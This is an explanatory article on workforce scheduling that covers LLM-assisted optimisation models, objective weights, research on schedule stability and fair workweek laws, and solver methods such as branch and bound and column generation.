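Four nights in a row would make the left side 4, so the solver cannot choose them. One such line is easy to write, but a full model with breaks, overtime and part-time contracts takes a specialist, which many organisations don't have. Language models can now write such a model from a description in ordinary language, but they make mistakes. They may leave out a rule that the description only implies, miscalculate a number, or add a plausible constraint that nobody asked for.

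Li, Zhang and Mak-Hau (2025), in *An LLM-powered MILP modelling engine for workforce scheduling guided by expert knowledge*, reduce these mistakes by giving the language model less to do. In their system, SMILO, experts first draw up a graph of everything that a certain type of scheduling problem can contain, such as its variables, constraints and possible objectives, and how these depend on one another. The system then works in three stages:

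1. It matches each sentence of the planner's description with parts of the graph. A sentence about lunch, for example, activates the parts that deal with breaks.
2. For each active part, a language model receives a specific question and extracts the details, such as how long the break is and when it may start.
3. An ordinary program inserts these details into formulas that the experts wrote in advance, and performs any calculations.

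The language model therefore reads the description but does not write the mathematics. An employer can also switch to another language model without retraining, which helps if the rules contain staff details that must stay on the employer's own systems.

SMILO produced correct models for 90% of the cases in each of five trials. Li and colleagues also tried the simpler method of asking a language model to write the whole model in one step, and the best of these attempts was right in at most 55% of cases in any trial. Language models have improved a good deal since then, so the one-step method would probably do better today.

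The test was also easier than a ward's roster because it left out tour scheduling, which combines shift scheduling (setting shifts and breaks within a day) with days-off scheduling (deciding which days people work). The test covered those two only separately, but a rule on rest between Monday's late shift and Tuesday's early one depends on both the days and the hours. Li and colleagues also built the test problems themselves, and a busy manager's explanation of the rules is likely to be less complete than a prepared description.

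If one model in ten is wrong, a planner needs a way to find the faulty ones. Errors are easier to find when experts have written the formulas, because the planner can check an entry such as "maximum consecutive nights: 3" without reading any algebra. When a language model has written the formula itself, the effect of an error depends on whether it makes the rule too strict or too loose.

Suppose the model limits each nurse to three nights a week, consecutive or not. This is too strict, because it forbids working Monday, Tuesday, Thursday and Friday nights, which the original rule allows. Someone will probably notice, since the solver may leave shifts empty or report that no schedule is possible. Li and colleagues mention an earlier chatbot that explains models to their users and diagnoses why a model has no solution.

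Suppose the model adds up only three nights instead of four and requires the total to be at most 3. No schedule can break this rule, so it has no effect. The solver will return a complete roster without warning, and that roster may score better than a correct one because the solver had more rosters to choose from.

A planner can catch both errors by testing the model on a few small rosters for which the right answer is known. The model should accept Monday, Tuesday, Thursday and Friday nights, and reject Monday to Thursday. Another test should cross the boundary between two rosters. If a nurse worked Saturday and Sunday nights at the end of the last roster, the model should reject Monday and Tuesday nights in the new one. Even with the correct inequality, it will wrongly accept them if nobody has loaded the previous week's shifts.

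## Choosing what a good schedule is

Even when every rule and record is correct, a solver usually has far more legal schedules to choose from than a manager could read. It returns the one with the best score, so the result depends on which factors the employer includes in the score and how heavily it weights them.

### A formula for comparing schedules

A simple objective function for a shop has four terms, and the solver looks for the schedule with the lowest total:

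$$\text{score} = L + w_U U + w_N N + w_P P$$

Here *L* is the week's labour cost in dollars, *U* is the hours of required work that nobody covers, *N* is the number of shifts the shop sets or changes at short notice, and *P* is the number of employees' requests the schedule does not meet. Each *w* is a weight, the dollar cost assigned to one such hour, shift or request.

Suppose the shop prices each uncovered hour at $40 and each unmet request at $10. It can choose between two legal schedules. Schedule A follows the latest forecast closely, while schedule B is mostly settled two weeks ahead.

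| | Schedule A | Schedule B |
|---|---|---|
| Labour cost | $10,000 | $10,300 |
| Uncovered hours | 4 | 10 |
| Short-notice shifts | 12 | 2 |
| Unmet requests | 10 | 6 |
| Score at $20 per short-notice shift | 10,500 | 10,800 |
| Score at $60 per short-notice shift | 10,980 | 10,880 |

At $20 per short-notice shift, schedule A scores 300 points better than schedule B. At $60, B scores 100 points better. The ranking reverses at $50, even though the shop, its customers and its staff are the same.

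A solver can find the best schedule for any set of weights, but it cannot determine which weights are right. Research can help by measuring how late changes affect sales or resignations, but managers still have to decide how much money the company should give up so that employees can plan their week. Companies can make this choice without realizing it. If the formula has no term for advance notice, its weight is zero, and the solver will change a dozen people's shifts even if that saves only a dollar.

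The total penalty also doesn't show how unmet requests are distributed among employees. Ten unmet requests add $100 in penalties whether ten employees lose one each or one employee loses all ten. An employer that wants to spread the losses more evenly can raise the penalty for each additional request the same person loses, or limit the losses per person with a hard constraint. A hard constraint works like an infinite weight, because the solver can't break it no matter how much keeping it adds to the wage bill.

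### Labour that follows demand

A scheduling system that puts only a small penalty on short notice will tend to produce just-in-time schedules. Their main advantage is that staffing matches demand. A garden centre that waits until Thursday for the weekend weather forecast can schedule ten people for a sunny Saturday and five for a wet one. If it had to decide three weeks earlier, it would pay idle staff on some Saturdays and lose customers on others.

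The advantage looks largest in planning models. Such models typically assume that employees are available whenever the employer needs them and work equally well on any schedule, as Lu, Du and Peng point out in *The Impact of Schedule Consistency on Shift Worker Productivity* (2022). If both assumptions held, late changes would not harm the employer.

Some of the savings come at workers' expense. An hourly employee whose six-hour shift ends after two hours loses two-thirds of the day's wages, and may already have paid for childcare. *How Well is Fair Workweek Working?* (Schneider and Harknett, 2026) gives US figures from the Shift Project, a survey of workers in shops, restaurants, hotels and logistics. Between 2023 and 2025, 59% of these workers regularly received their schedules less than two weeks ahead. In the month before they were surveyed, 26% had worked an on-call shift and 42% had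 closed the workplace one night and opened it the next morning (a "clopening"). Employers had changed the timing of a shift for 63% and cancelled a shift for 15%. The project recruits respondents through ads on Facebook and Instagram, so the percentages may not match the whole sector.

Earlier research links unstable schedules to poor sleep, fragile household finances and behaviour problems in workers' children. Jobs with unstable schedules often also have low pay and few benefits, so these links alone don't establish that the schedules cause the problems. Studies that track what happens when scheduling changes give better evidence about the effects on workers' lives and whether employers lose money by offering steadier hours.

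### What steadier schedules are worth to employers

The clothing retailer Gap allowed researchers to run a randomised experiment in 28 stores around San Francisco and Chicago from November 2015 to August 2016. Chance decided which stores would adopt a bundle of new practices. According to Kesavan and colleagues' *Doing Well by Doing Good* (2021), the practices aimed to improve four qualities of a schedule:

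- consistency, or similar days and hours from week to week
- predictability, or knowing the schedule well ahead
- adequacy, or enough hours
- employees' control over when they work

The bundle had five parts, one of which used technology to make shifts easier to change.

Store productivity rose by 5.1%, because sales rose by 3.3% while labour fell by 1.8%. These figures compare stores by their randomly assigned group, regardless of how fully managers carried out the practices. This prevents the most enthusiastic managers from skewing the result, but full use of the practices might have brought larger gains.

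Kesavan and colleagues also interviewed managers and analysed shift records. They concluded that employees made more effort and found it easier to work their planned shifts. Keeping to planned shifts helps explain how labour could fall while sales rose, because when an employee arrives late, a colleague may have to stay on, and the store pays for hours it did not plan.

The experiment is strong evidence that steadier schedules need not cost a retailer money, but Lu and colleagues note that it tested so many practices together that the effect of any single one is hard to isolate. Control over shifts might have produced most of the gain, with advance notice adding very little. The 28 stores also belonged to one company, which agreed to take part and helped pay for the research.

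*Call to Duty*, by Kamalahmadi, Yu and Zhou (2021), isolates the effect of notice using 1,444,044 transactions from 25 restaurants of an American chain. The chain normally posted servers' shifts a week ahead, but added some at short notice, mostly two days, and others on the same day. According to Brookings' *How to design predictable scheduling laws*, a same-day change meant asking a server to stay beyond the end of a shift. Hourly pay was the same regardless of notice.

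Shifts with two days' notice did not harm servers' productivity overall. Same-day changes reduced it by 4.4%, or about $26 on $600 of sales, perhaps because servers made less effort to suggest a dessert or a more expensive drink. Even an employer that cared only about revenue could therefore justify giving substantial weight to avoiding same-day changes.

By the same reasoning, it would put almost no weight on changes made two days ahead. However, the transactions measure only what happens in the restaurant. A server who learns on Wednesday about a Friday shift may have to spend Thursday looking for a babysitter, even if she sells just as much on Friday.

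Kamalahmadi and colleagues accept that just-in-time scheduling reduces staffing levels and labour costs, and they built a scheduling model that weighs this benefit against the lost productivity. In a case study, the model's recommended schedules had fewer same-day changes and more servers scheduled in advance. They calculated that this approach could raise expected profit by up to 1%, but no restaurant tested it.

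A schedule can be predictable without being consistent. A manager might announce three weeks ahead that a cashier will work on Monday morning one week and Saturday night the next. To study consistency separately, Lu and colleagues used scanner records from 126 cashiers at a local grocery chain, covering more than 1.2 million shopping baskets. They measured how many items a cashier scanned per second, and whether each shift fell at the same hours and on the same weekdays as the cashier's earlier shifts.

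Working consistent hours made cashiers 0.95% faster on average, and working consistent days made them 1.63% faster, or about 24 more items an hour for a cashier who scans 1,500. Among cashiers hired during the study, the gains were 3.39% for consistent hours and 7.93% for consistent days. Regular hours may help people sleep and organise their family life, and experienced cashiers may have learned to cope with irregular ones. Managers often reward long-serving staff with better schedules, so the most consistent hours may go to the cashiers whose speed improves least as a result.

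The analysis adjusts for differences between cashiers, checkouts, days and hours, but nobody assigned the schedules at random. It also covers only one grocer, and faster scanning saves money only if customers are waiting or there is other work to do.

Turnover may cost more than slow scanning, because a shop has to recruit and train a replacement for everyone who leaves. In *The Solution to Service-Worker Churn*, Gallino and Apaolaza (2026) analyzed 280 million shifts worked by 1.3 million employees at 20 large American retailers. They described the schedules with 166 variables, covering consistency, predictability, control, fatigue and fairness. They used LASSO regression, which discards variables of little predictive value, to find which variables best predicted who left.

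Retailers that gave two to three weeks' notice lost around 5% of their staff each month, and those that gave less than a week lost 7% to 8%. But one retailer that gave 12 days' notice lost under 4%, while another that gave similar notice lost nearly twice that share. Turnover was also generally lower where managers approved most requests for changes, yet the company with the lowest turnover approved only two-thirds.

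The best predictors of turnover varied by type of shop and employee. In busy grocery and convenience stores, they were physical fatigue and short rests between shifts. In fashion and cosmetics, where staff depend on commission and regular clients, fairness and consistency mattered more. Part-timers and newer employees were more sensitive to short rests and unstable start times, while full-timers were more sensitive to whether colleagues got better treatment. At two of the retailers, scheduling had almost no effect on turnover.

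These predictions come from records, so they don't establish that changing a schedule would keep anyone in the job. A retailer that posts schedules early may also pay better or have kinder managers, so Gallino and Apaolaza advise companies to test changes at a few sites first. If the patterns hold, a chain that uses one set of weights everywhere is probably paying for schedule features that some of its employees hardly value.

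### Laws that put a price on late changes

An employer that counts only its own costs will tend to set the weight on short notice too low, because workers bear some of the harm. Predictive scheduling laws, also called fair workweek laws in the US, make late changes more expensive for the employer. San Francisco introduced the first in 2015, and eight other municipalities and the state of Oregon have followed. These laws apply whether a person or software makes the schedule, unlike laws that require a person to review automated decisions. Most cover retail and food service, although Chicago's also covers health care, warehouses, manufacturing and other industries.

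The table gives the main rules in five places, as Schneider and Harknett list them.

| Place | Notice | Extra pay for a changed shift time | Extra pay for a cancelled or shortened shift | Shifts too close together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 14 days | 1 to 4 hours' pay | 1 to 4 hours' pay | No rule |
| Oregon | 14 days | 1 hour's pay | Half the pay for the lost hours | Right to refuse; 1.5 times normal pay |
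| New York City, fast food | 14 days | $10 to $15 | $20 to $75 | Right to refuse; $100 |
| Chicago | 14 days | 1 hour's pay | 1 hour's pay, or half the pay for the lost hours if notice is under 24 hours | Right to refuse; 1.25 times normal pay |
| Los Angeles | 14 days | 1 hour's pay | Half the pay for the lost hours | Right to refuse; 1.5 times normal pay |

The Los Angeles law, as described in the appendix to Kwon and Raman's study, covers retailers with at least 300 employees worldwide. If a manager moves a shift from Monday to Tuesday five days ahead, the employee receives an extra hour's pay. If the manager cuts a six-hour shift to four hours, the employee receives half the pay for the two lost hours. The employer owes nothing extra when the employee asked for the change or volunteered to cover for an absent colleague.

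A law of this kind allows short-notice shifts but makes the employer pay extra for them. If staff in the imaginary shop earn $20 an hour, an extra hour's pay raises the weight on a short-notice shift from $20 to $40. The result doesn't switch until the weight reaches $50, so the solver would keep schedule A and the shop would pay its staff for the inconvenience.

Kwon and Raman's *The Real Effects of Fair Workweek Laws on Work Schedules* uses records from seven retail chains to measure what changed in Los Angeles after its law took effect in April 2023. Average notice of a shift rose by 1.31 days, and the share of shifts with less than 14 days' notice fell from 49.9% to 34.8%. Kwon and Raman found no increase in turnover, and no evidence that employers cut hours, hired fewer people, used more part-timers or closed stores earlier, as critics of such laws had feared.

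The improvement came from managers settling their changes earlier, not from the software. All seven chains used the same commercial scheduling tool, which typically drafted schedules three to four weeks ahead, and none changed its algorithm, forecasts or planning horizon because of the law. Kwon and Raman measure notice from a manager's last change to a shift, so a schedule drafted weeks ahead could still count as late.

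Start times and weekly hours varied as much as they had before the law, which permits this as long as the employer announces schedules 14 days ahead. The law therefore improved predictability but not the consistency that made the grocery cashiers faster. New York's fast-food law goes further, and since 2021 has required regular schedules and barred employers from cutting a worker's hours by more than 15% without the worker's consent or a good economic reason.

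Los Angeles raised its minimum wage from $16.04 to $16.78 in July 2023, which could have skewed the results. Kwon and Raman checked an earlier rise and found no effect on notice. They could not tell whether managers or employees asked for the late changes, so some of the remaining 34.8% may reflect flexibility that workers wanted.

Studies of other places mostly agree. Schneider and Harknett reviewed nine studies, including three by them or their team, and every one that measured notice found an improvement. The largest, *Fair Workweek Laws in the U.S.*, by Schneider, Harknett and Arbeláez (2026), surveyed 87,123 workers and combined the effects of five laws. The share of workers with at least two weeks' notice rose by 13 percentage points, and the share who had worked a clopening in the past month fell by 8 points. Shift cancellations and on-call work did not change significantly. After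 Seattle's law took effect, workers there also slept better and had less trouble paying for basic needs, which supports the view that schedules themselves cause some of the harm.

Two studies in the review found possible side effects. One found that part-time work rose by 9 percentage points under four of the laws, although it had to assume that people worked in the city where they lived. The other found no overall loss of jobs in Oregon, but in some of its models women's employment and hours fell while men's rose. Managers may have thought men were more reliable under the new limits, or men may have been more willing to accept illegal late changes to their schedules.

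### Why scheduling software and the laws fit badly

Almost half of Seattle's covered workers still had less than two weeks' notice after the law took effect, which suggests that many employers did not comply. Software could help employers comply by counting days of notice, calculating extra pay and recording every change. Lynn and colleagues looked at the websites of 38 scheduling products and found that 32 advertised help with labour laws and 23 mentioned specific fair workweek rules. Through interviews, they also found several reasons why such features often disappoint.

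Some rules are too vague to program. Suppose an employee asks to leave early and the employer still pays for the full shift. The software may record the early departure as a change by the employer, and a lawyer for employers did not know whether the employer would owe extra pay. Developers have to guess or ask the customer's legal team. Regulators left some of these gaps on purpose because they feared that companies would use detailed guidance to find loopholes.

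The laws also don't fit the way companies have built their software. Most require an employer to offer extra hours to existing staff before hiring anyone new, but the software usually handles hiring and scheduling separately. Vendors have little financial reason to rebuild their products for rules that apply in a few cities.

Managers can get around the rules even when the program applies them correctly. In some systems, the manager selects the reason for a late change, and regulators have seen managers choose whichever one avoided extra pay. Some laws require employees to consent before working extra time, but a cashier with a queue of customers cannot stop to sign a form on a tablet. The manager therefore collects the consent afterwards, and the record no longer shows what happened.

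One regulator described a design in which employees first saw a screen that waived their extra pay, and could accept the money only after declining the waiver. A scheduling system can therefore produce a complete set of consent forms even when few workers understood what they were signing. This is why regulators ask for text messages and workers' testimony as well as the software's records. The interviews, from 2022 and 2023, don't establish how common such designs are.

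New York City's case against Starbucks used both company data and reports from hundreds of employees. The city began investigating in 2022 after dozens of complaints, and found more than half a million violations at over 300 locations since 2021, according to *Mayor Adams, DCWP Announce $38 Million Settlement With Starbucks* (New York City Mayor's Office, 2025). Most employees had never received a regular schedule. Starbucks also routinely cut people's hours by more than 15%, and hired new workers while denying extra shifts to existing ones.

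In December 2025 Starbucks agreed to pay $38.9 million, including $35.5 million to more than 15,000 workers. Most will receive $50 for each week they worked between July 2021 and July 2024, so someone who worked for a year and a half of that period gets $3,900. Starbucks said the law "treats almost any adjustment as a potential issue" and limits flexibility that many employees value (Restaurant Dive, 2025). Chipotle had settled with New York City for $20 million in 2022. The city has since obtained another $2.3 million from Walgreens and three other companies over scheduling and paid time off, according to Law360's *NYC Hits Walgreens, 3 Others With $2.3M In Worker Pay Fines*.

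The Starbucks settlement is the largest of its kind in the city's history, but it comes to less than $78 per violation. That is close to the $75 a fast-food employer may owe for one cancelled shift and less than the $100 for a clopening. An employer that cares only about cost would save little by following the law, unless it counts legal fees and bad publicity.

### Weights that workers choose

Laws can set a minimum standard for everyone, but they cannot supply a solver with individual employees' preferences, such as whether an employee wants to work weekends. Lee, Nigam and colleagues, in *Participatory Algorithmic Management for Worker Well-Being* (2021), built a web tool that lets workers produce their own weights. They tried it with 25 shift workers, most of them in fast food, retail or other services.

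The worker first chooses which features of a schedule matter, such as preferred shift times, total hours or the same days each week, and rates the importance of each as low, medium or high. The tool then presents pairs of imaginary schedules and asks which is better. From the answers, it estimates a weight for each feature using a logistic regression. If $u_A$ and $u_B$ are the sums of the weights of the features that schedules A and B have, the model gives the probability that the worker prefers A as

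$$P(\text{A over B}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(u_A-u_B)}}$$

Suppose preferred shift times have a weight of 0.8 and long total hours a weight of 0.3. If schedule A offers only preferred times and schedule B only long hours, the difference is 0.5 and the worker has a 62% probability of choosing A. Finally, the worker compares these weights with the original ratings and decides which set to keep.

The comparisons changed some people's minds. One woman had said she cared most about her total hours and a steady number of working days. Her choices suggested that she cared most about working only on weekdays and that total hours ranked nearly last, and she agreed. Almost every feature mattered most to at least one of the 25 workers, so a single weight for "unmet requests" would misrepresent many of them.

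Workers also used the tool to say how managers should divide shifts between colleagues. Most gave priority to reliable and productive colleagues, then to those in need, and gave seniority the least weight. After the comparisons, they put somewhat less weight on merit and more on whether a colleague had received too few hours.

However, the models of workers' own preferences correctly predicted only 56% of the choices that Lee and colleagues had not used to estimate the weights, compared with 50% for guessing. The models of fair management reached 84%. Fifteen of the 25 workers still wanted their schedules to use the estimated weights rather than their own ratings, but they had paid more attention to whether the weights looked right than to how well they predicted choices. Longer questionnaires or records of the shifts people actually swap might make the models more accurate.

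An employer could put these weights into the objective function in place of the single penalty for an unmet request. It would have to scale them so that each worker's weights add up to the same total, or the solver would favour workers who rated everything as very important. Workers could still exaggerate how much they dislike unpopular shifts, and the employer would still decide how much preferences count relative to labour cost. Lee and colleagues showed example schedules to three managers, who liked the idea, but no workplace used the models to make a real schedule.

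### How train crews' objections became constraints

Netherlands Railways gave its crews more influence after a strike. Its passenger operator employed more than 6,500 drivers and conductors at 29 depots. In June 2001 it introduced rules that restricted each crew to fewer routes and, in principle, let crews change trains only at their meal break. Management wanted to prevent a late train from delaying its crew's next train. Staff nicknamed the rules "Church Circles" because crews went round and round the same places.

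Crews then complained that their work had become monotonous, according to *Reinventing Crew Scheduling at Netherlands Railways* (Abbink, Fischetti and colleagues, 2004), later published in *Interfaces*. They also thought it unfair that a few depots now handled nearly all the lines where passengers were aggressive. The depot in The Hague, for example, did all the work on the line through Zoetermeer. Crews had gone on strike for several days before the rules took effect, and an agreement in April 2001 gave the works council, which represents employees, a chance to develop an alternative.

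The council's advisers first held discussions with 700 people across all the depots. They then randomly selected 300, who met in four groups of 75 at a series of two-day conferences. Planners translated the groups' wishes into parameters for TURNI, the company's scheduling software, and brought the results back to the next conference. After hundreds of runs, the parties had five main alternatives, each with known effects on the number of crew needed, the number of changes between trains and the variety of the work. In May 2002 the works council chose one called "Sharing Sweet and Sour", and management accepted it after further negotiation.

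The new rules turned the complaints into numbers. Each depot had to have a minimum number of routes and could have no more than a set percentage of its work on lines with aggressive passengers. Another limit kept these percentages from differing too much between depots. For monotony, the planners defined the repetition in a duty, which is one person's work for a day:

$$\text{RID}_d = \frac{\text{number of routes in duty } d}{\text{number of different routes in duty } d}$$

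A driver who covers eight stretches of track has a value of 4 if those stretches are on two different routes, and 2 if they are on four. The average had to stay below 2.7 across the company and below 3.0 at each depot.

A solver can handle this average as an ordinary linear constraint. Let $x_d$ be 1 if the schedule uses duty $d$ and 0 if not. For each depot, the rule becomes

$$\sum_{d\ \text{in depot}} (\text{RID}_d - 3)\,x_d \le 0$$

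A duty with a value of 4 adds 1 to the sum, so the depot needs a duty with a value of 2, or several with values slightly below 3, to balance it. Within these limits, the software still looked mainly for the schedule with the fewest duties.

The railway introduced the rules in December 2002. For the 2004 timetable, it had 3.2% more work to cover but needed only 1.2% more duties, a saving of about 2%, or over $7 million a year. Management gave up part of this to make the schedules more acceptable to crews, which left $4.8 million. Punctuality rose from about 80% to 85%, although new trains and better track maintenance contributed. Abbink and colleagues had reason to report favourably, since they include employees of the railway, its consultants and the company that makes TURNI. But the rules lasted, and van Rossum, Dollevoet and Huisman (2022) discuss them in a study of how to divide work fairly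 between the railway's crew bases.

The software could calculate what each proposal would cost, which made it harder for either side to exaggerate. People still had to decide how much aggression the Eindhoven crews should accept to relieve the crews in The Hague. The crews accepted the compromise partly because they had helped to make it. But the traffic controllers complained that the more varied duties were harder to reconstruct when a serious disruption stopped the trains.

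## Computing and repairing the schedule

Once an employer has settled its rules and weights, finding the best schedule is a calculation. A small example has three people, three shifts, and a penalty for assigning each person to each shift.

| | Early | Late | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| Ben | 2 | 6 | 9 |
| Cai | 4 | 3 | 5 |

A manager who repeatedly picks the remaining match with the fewest points first puts Ana on the early shift, at 1 point, and then Cai on the late shift, at 3. That leaves Ben with the night shift, at 9, for a total of 13. In the best schedule, Ana works the late shift, Ben the early and Cai the night, for a total of 9. Ana and Cai's combined points rise by 3, but Ben's fall by 7.

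Researchers call the first method greedy because each step takes the best available option, regardless of what that leaves for later steps. A manager who fills the popular shifts first can make the same mistake.

Three people can fill three shifts in six ways, so the manager could check them all. On a ward with 20 nurses, each nurse has four options a day: early, late, night or off. Over 28 days, that makes 560 choices, so there are 4⁵⁶⁰, or about 10³³⁷, possible rosters. A computer that had checked a billion billion rosters a second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10³⁶.

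Rosters are hard to compute partly because there are so many possible ones, and partly because each choice restricts others. If Ana works late on Monday, she can't start early on Tuesday, so someone else must, and that person may then reach the weekly limit by Friday. If each person takes only one shift and no rule connects the shifts, a method from the 1950s quickly finds the best match of people to shifts, even for thousands of people.

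### Writing the roster as an integer programme

An integer programme, in which every unknown must be a whole number, can combine many rules like the earlier limit of three nights in a row. Let $x_{n,d,s}$ be 1 if nurse $n$ works shift $s$ on day $d$, and 0 if not. The ward with 20 nurses has 1,680 of these yes-or-no variables. A simple version of the roster is then

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{minimise}\quad & \sum_i w_i v_i + 100\sum_{d,s} u_{d,s} + \sum_{d,s} o_{d,s} \\
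\text{subject to}\quad & \sum_n x_{n,d,s} + u_{d,s} - o_{d,s} = r_{d,s} && \text{(coverage)} \\
& \sum_s x_{n,d,s} \le 1 && \text{(one shift a day)} \\
& x_{n,d,\text{late}} + x_{n,d+1,\text{early}} \le 1 && \text{(rest)}
\end{aligned}
$$

For each shift, $r$ is the number of nurses required, $u$ is the number missing, and $o$ is the number of surplus nurses. For each request $i$, $v_i$ is 1 if the roster doesn't meet it, and $w_i$ is its weight. If Ana has asked not to work the late shift on Friday, $v_i$ for that request is the variable for Ana, Friday and late.

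The penalties of 100 and 1 come from test rosters that Goel, Alimohammadi and Daw (2026) used in *ASTOR* to compare language models. In those tests, a request weighs 1, 2 or 3 points, so the solver would deny 33 of the strongest requests before it left one place empty. Coverage is a soft constraint here. If it were hard, a week with too few nurses would have no solution, and the manager would get no roster.

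### What the toll collectors' schedules showed

The first schedules of this kind were simpler because it didn't matter who worked which shift. In 1954 Edie knew how many toll booths the Port of New York Authority needed in each half-hour, but drew up the collectors' shifts by trial and error, moving starting times and breaks around on a chart. On a midweek day in the summer of 1953, the George Washington Bridge needed 344 booth-hours. Each collector worked 6¼ hours, so the bridge needed at least 55.04 collectors, and Edie's schedule used 56.

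Edie then tried the method for a week at the Lincoln Tunnel. Each collector received a slip listing booth assignments and breaks, and had to follow it strictly. Until then, a sergeant had decided when to open booths and send people on breaks. All week there were no long queues or postponed breaks, although at times slightly too many booths were open. People had made the schedule, but the trial showed that a schedule fixed in advance could replace a supervisor's decisions during the shift, at least where traffic was fairly regular.

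The mathematician George Dantzig soon replaced the trial and error with a linear programme, which has the same form as an integer programme but allows fractions. In Dantzig's *A Comment on Edie's "Traffic Delays at Toll Booths"* (1954), $x_j$ is the number of collectors who start at half-hour $j$, and $b_t$ is the number of booths needed in half-hour $t$:

$$\text{minimise } \sum_j x_j \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_j a_{t,j}\,x_j \ge b_t \quad\text{for every } t$$

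Here $a_{t,j}$ is 1 if a collector who started at $j$ is in a booth at $t$, and 0 during the meal break or outside the shift. Dantzig found that people could often solve such problems by hand in one to two hours.

The answer may call for 12.5 collectors to start at 7:00. The Port Authority could round this up to 13 at little cost, because any collector would do. On a ward, a solution that gives half of Monday night to Ana and half to Ben can't be used as a roster, but it gives the solver a limit on how good any real roster could be.

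### Branch and bound

Solvers use such fractional solutions in a method called branch and bound. Suppose the surgical ward needs one extra nurse each day from Friday to Sunday, and an agency sells three two-day packages: Friday and Saturday for $1,000, Saturday and Sunday for $1,100, and Friday and Sunday for $1,300.

1. The solver first allows fractions. Half of each package covers every day exactly once and costs $1,700. No real purchase can be cheaper, so $1,700 is a lower bound.
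2. It then splits the problem into two branches. In one, the ward buys the Friday and Saturday package; in the other, it doesn't.
3. In the first branch, the cheapest way to cover Sunday is the $1,100 package. The total is $2,100, with no fractions, so this is the best solution so far.
4. In the second branch, the ward needs both remaining packages, for $2,400. The solver discards this branch because it can't beat $2,100.

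For a full roster, the solver splits the branches repeatedly. It can discard a branch, which may contain more rosters than any computer could list, as soon as the branch's lower bound exceeds the cost of the best roster found so far.

With this method, the employer can also see how much a longer search could gain. If the best roster so far scores 505 and the lower bound is 500, no roster can be more than 5 points better, and the manager may decide to stop. Planners tend to choose branch and bound when costs and penalties can simply be added together and they want to know how close they are to the best possible score. It works poorly when the fractional solutions score much better than any real roster, because the solver can then discard very few branches.

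### Column generation for airline crews

Airlines also have to account for their crews' changing locations. They build crews' work from pairings, which are sequences of flights that start and end at a crew's home base and last one to about five days. Planners first choose pairings that cover every flight, and later assign named people to them.

Anbil, Forrest and Pulleyblank (1998), in *Column Generation and the Airline Crew Pairing Problem*, give each possible pairing $j$ a cost $c_j$ and a yes-or-no variable $x_j$:

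$$\text{minimise } \sum_j c_j x_j \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{j\ \text{covering}\ i} x_j = 1 \quad\text{for every flight } i$$

This model needs no separate rest rules, because the airline creates only legal pairings. One large American airline allowed at most eight hours of flying per duty and required at least 40 minutes between connecting flights. Some rules depended on each other. For example, a crew normally had nine hours of rest, which the airline could cut to eight and a half only if the next rest was at least ten and a half.

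The difficulty is the number of pairings. One fleet had 773 flights and 568,000 possible one-day duties, but about 100 trillion pairings. No computer could hold a variable for each of them. Column generation avoids this by creating pairings only when they might help:

1. The solver starts with a small set of pairings that covers every flight.
2. It finds the cheapest combination of these, allowing fractions. The calculation also gives each flight a price, which measures how much covering that flight adds to the total cost.
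3. It searches for a new pairing that costs less than the combined prices of its flights.
4. It adds any such pairing to the set and repeats the calculation. When no such pairing exists, no unused pairing can improve the fractional solution.

In the agency example, the prices in the fractional solution are $600 for Friday, $400 for Saturday and $700 for Sunday. If the agency offers a package for all three days at $1,500, the solver adds it, because those days cost $1,700 at current prices. The solver can ignore a three-day package at $1,800 without testing it in any combination.

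The solver must still remove the fractions. Ruling out one pairing among trillions would achieve little, because thousands of others are nearly identical. Anbil and colleagues instead look for two flights that the fractional solution nearly always gives to the same crew, one after the other. They join these into a single flight, which shrinks the problem, and repeat until fewer than 100 flights remain. This method doesn't guarantee the cheapest plan, but it produces a very good one in reasonable time.

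The savings were large in dollars but small as a share of crew costs. *Recent Advances in Crew-Pairing Optimization at American Airlines* (1991) reports that the airline's system, TRIP, saved more than $20 million a year. American's crews cost over $1.3 billion a year, according to figures quoted in University of Washington course material, so the saving was about 1.5%. United Airlines saved $16 million a year with a similar system, according to *Flight Crew Scheduling*. Both savings figures come from people who worked on the systems, but American also sold TRIP to ten other major airlines and a railroad, which suggests that outsiders found the savings credible.

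### Constraint programming and local search

Constraint programming applies the rules first and deals with cost later. The program keeps a list of each person's remaining options and removes any that would break a rule.

Suppose Tuesday needs one person on each shift. Ana worked late on Monday, so the program rules out the early shift for her. Ben and Cai don't work nights, so Ana must take the night shift. The program first tries Ben on early and Cai on late. It then finds that Wednesday's early shift can't be filled, because only Cai could have worked it. It goes back, swaps Ben and Cai, and continues. Modern programs also record the cause of such a dead end to avoid repeating it elsewhere in the search.

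This approach suits schedules with many strict, awkward rules, where finding any legal schedule is hard. It is often weaker when nearly every schedule is legal and the best one depends on hundreds of small penalties, because it can then rule out few options. Google's free solver CP-SAT therefore combines constraint programming with lower bounds from linear programming.

Local search starts with a complete schedule and improves it through small changes. The greedy schedule for Ana, Ben and Cai costs 13. If Ben and Cai swap shifts, the cost falls to 12. If Ana and Ben then swap, it falls to 9, and no further swap lowers it.

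In larger rosters, the search can get stuck. For example, three nurses might all gain by rotating their shifts, even though every swap between two of them makes the roster worse. Many programs therefore accept some changes for the worse. Tabu search makes the best available change, even if it makes the roster worse, and does not undo recent changes for a while.

Employers often choose local search for very large schedules, or when they need a decent answer within seconds. But it gives no lower bound, so a manager whose roster scores 505 cannot tell whether the best possible score is 500 or 300.

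### Tests on nurses' rosters

Researchers have compared these methods in public competitions. In the first International Nurse Rostering Competition, in 2010, programs had about ten seconds, ten minutes or ten hours to make a four-week roster, depending on the size of the problem. The winning team combined integer programming with local search. Researchers have since proved which rosters are the best possible for most of the competition's problems.

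Integer programming also won the second competition, which began in 2014 and was closer to a ward's routine. Programs had to set each week's roster before receiving the next week's requirements, so a nurse who worked too many weekends early on might be unavailable later.

The competitions leave little doubt that computers can solve rosters for dozens of nurses. But the organisers supplied every rule, penalty and staffing requirement in a file, while the managers Drake interviewed often had their rules only in their heads.

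*Using data science to optimise nurses' shift patterns in acute hospitals* (Emmanuel, 2025), a doctoral thesis at the University of Southampton, uses the same techniques to protect nurses' health. It first analyses a national survey of nurses and 1.4 million roster records from two English hospital trusts. Each return to work after less than 11.5 hours' rest was associated with 23% higher odds of sickness absence over the following week. The odds were also higher when more than about 30% of a nurse's shifts lasted twelve hours or longer.

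Emmanuel turned these results into penalties of 1, 5, 25 and 125. The penalty is 125 for a quick return to work and 25 for each long shift above a set number, so the solver would schedule four long shifts above that number to avoid one quick return.

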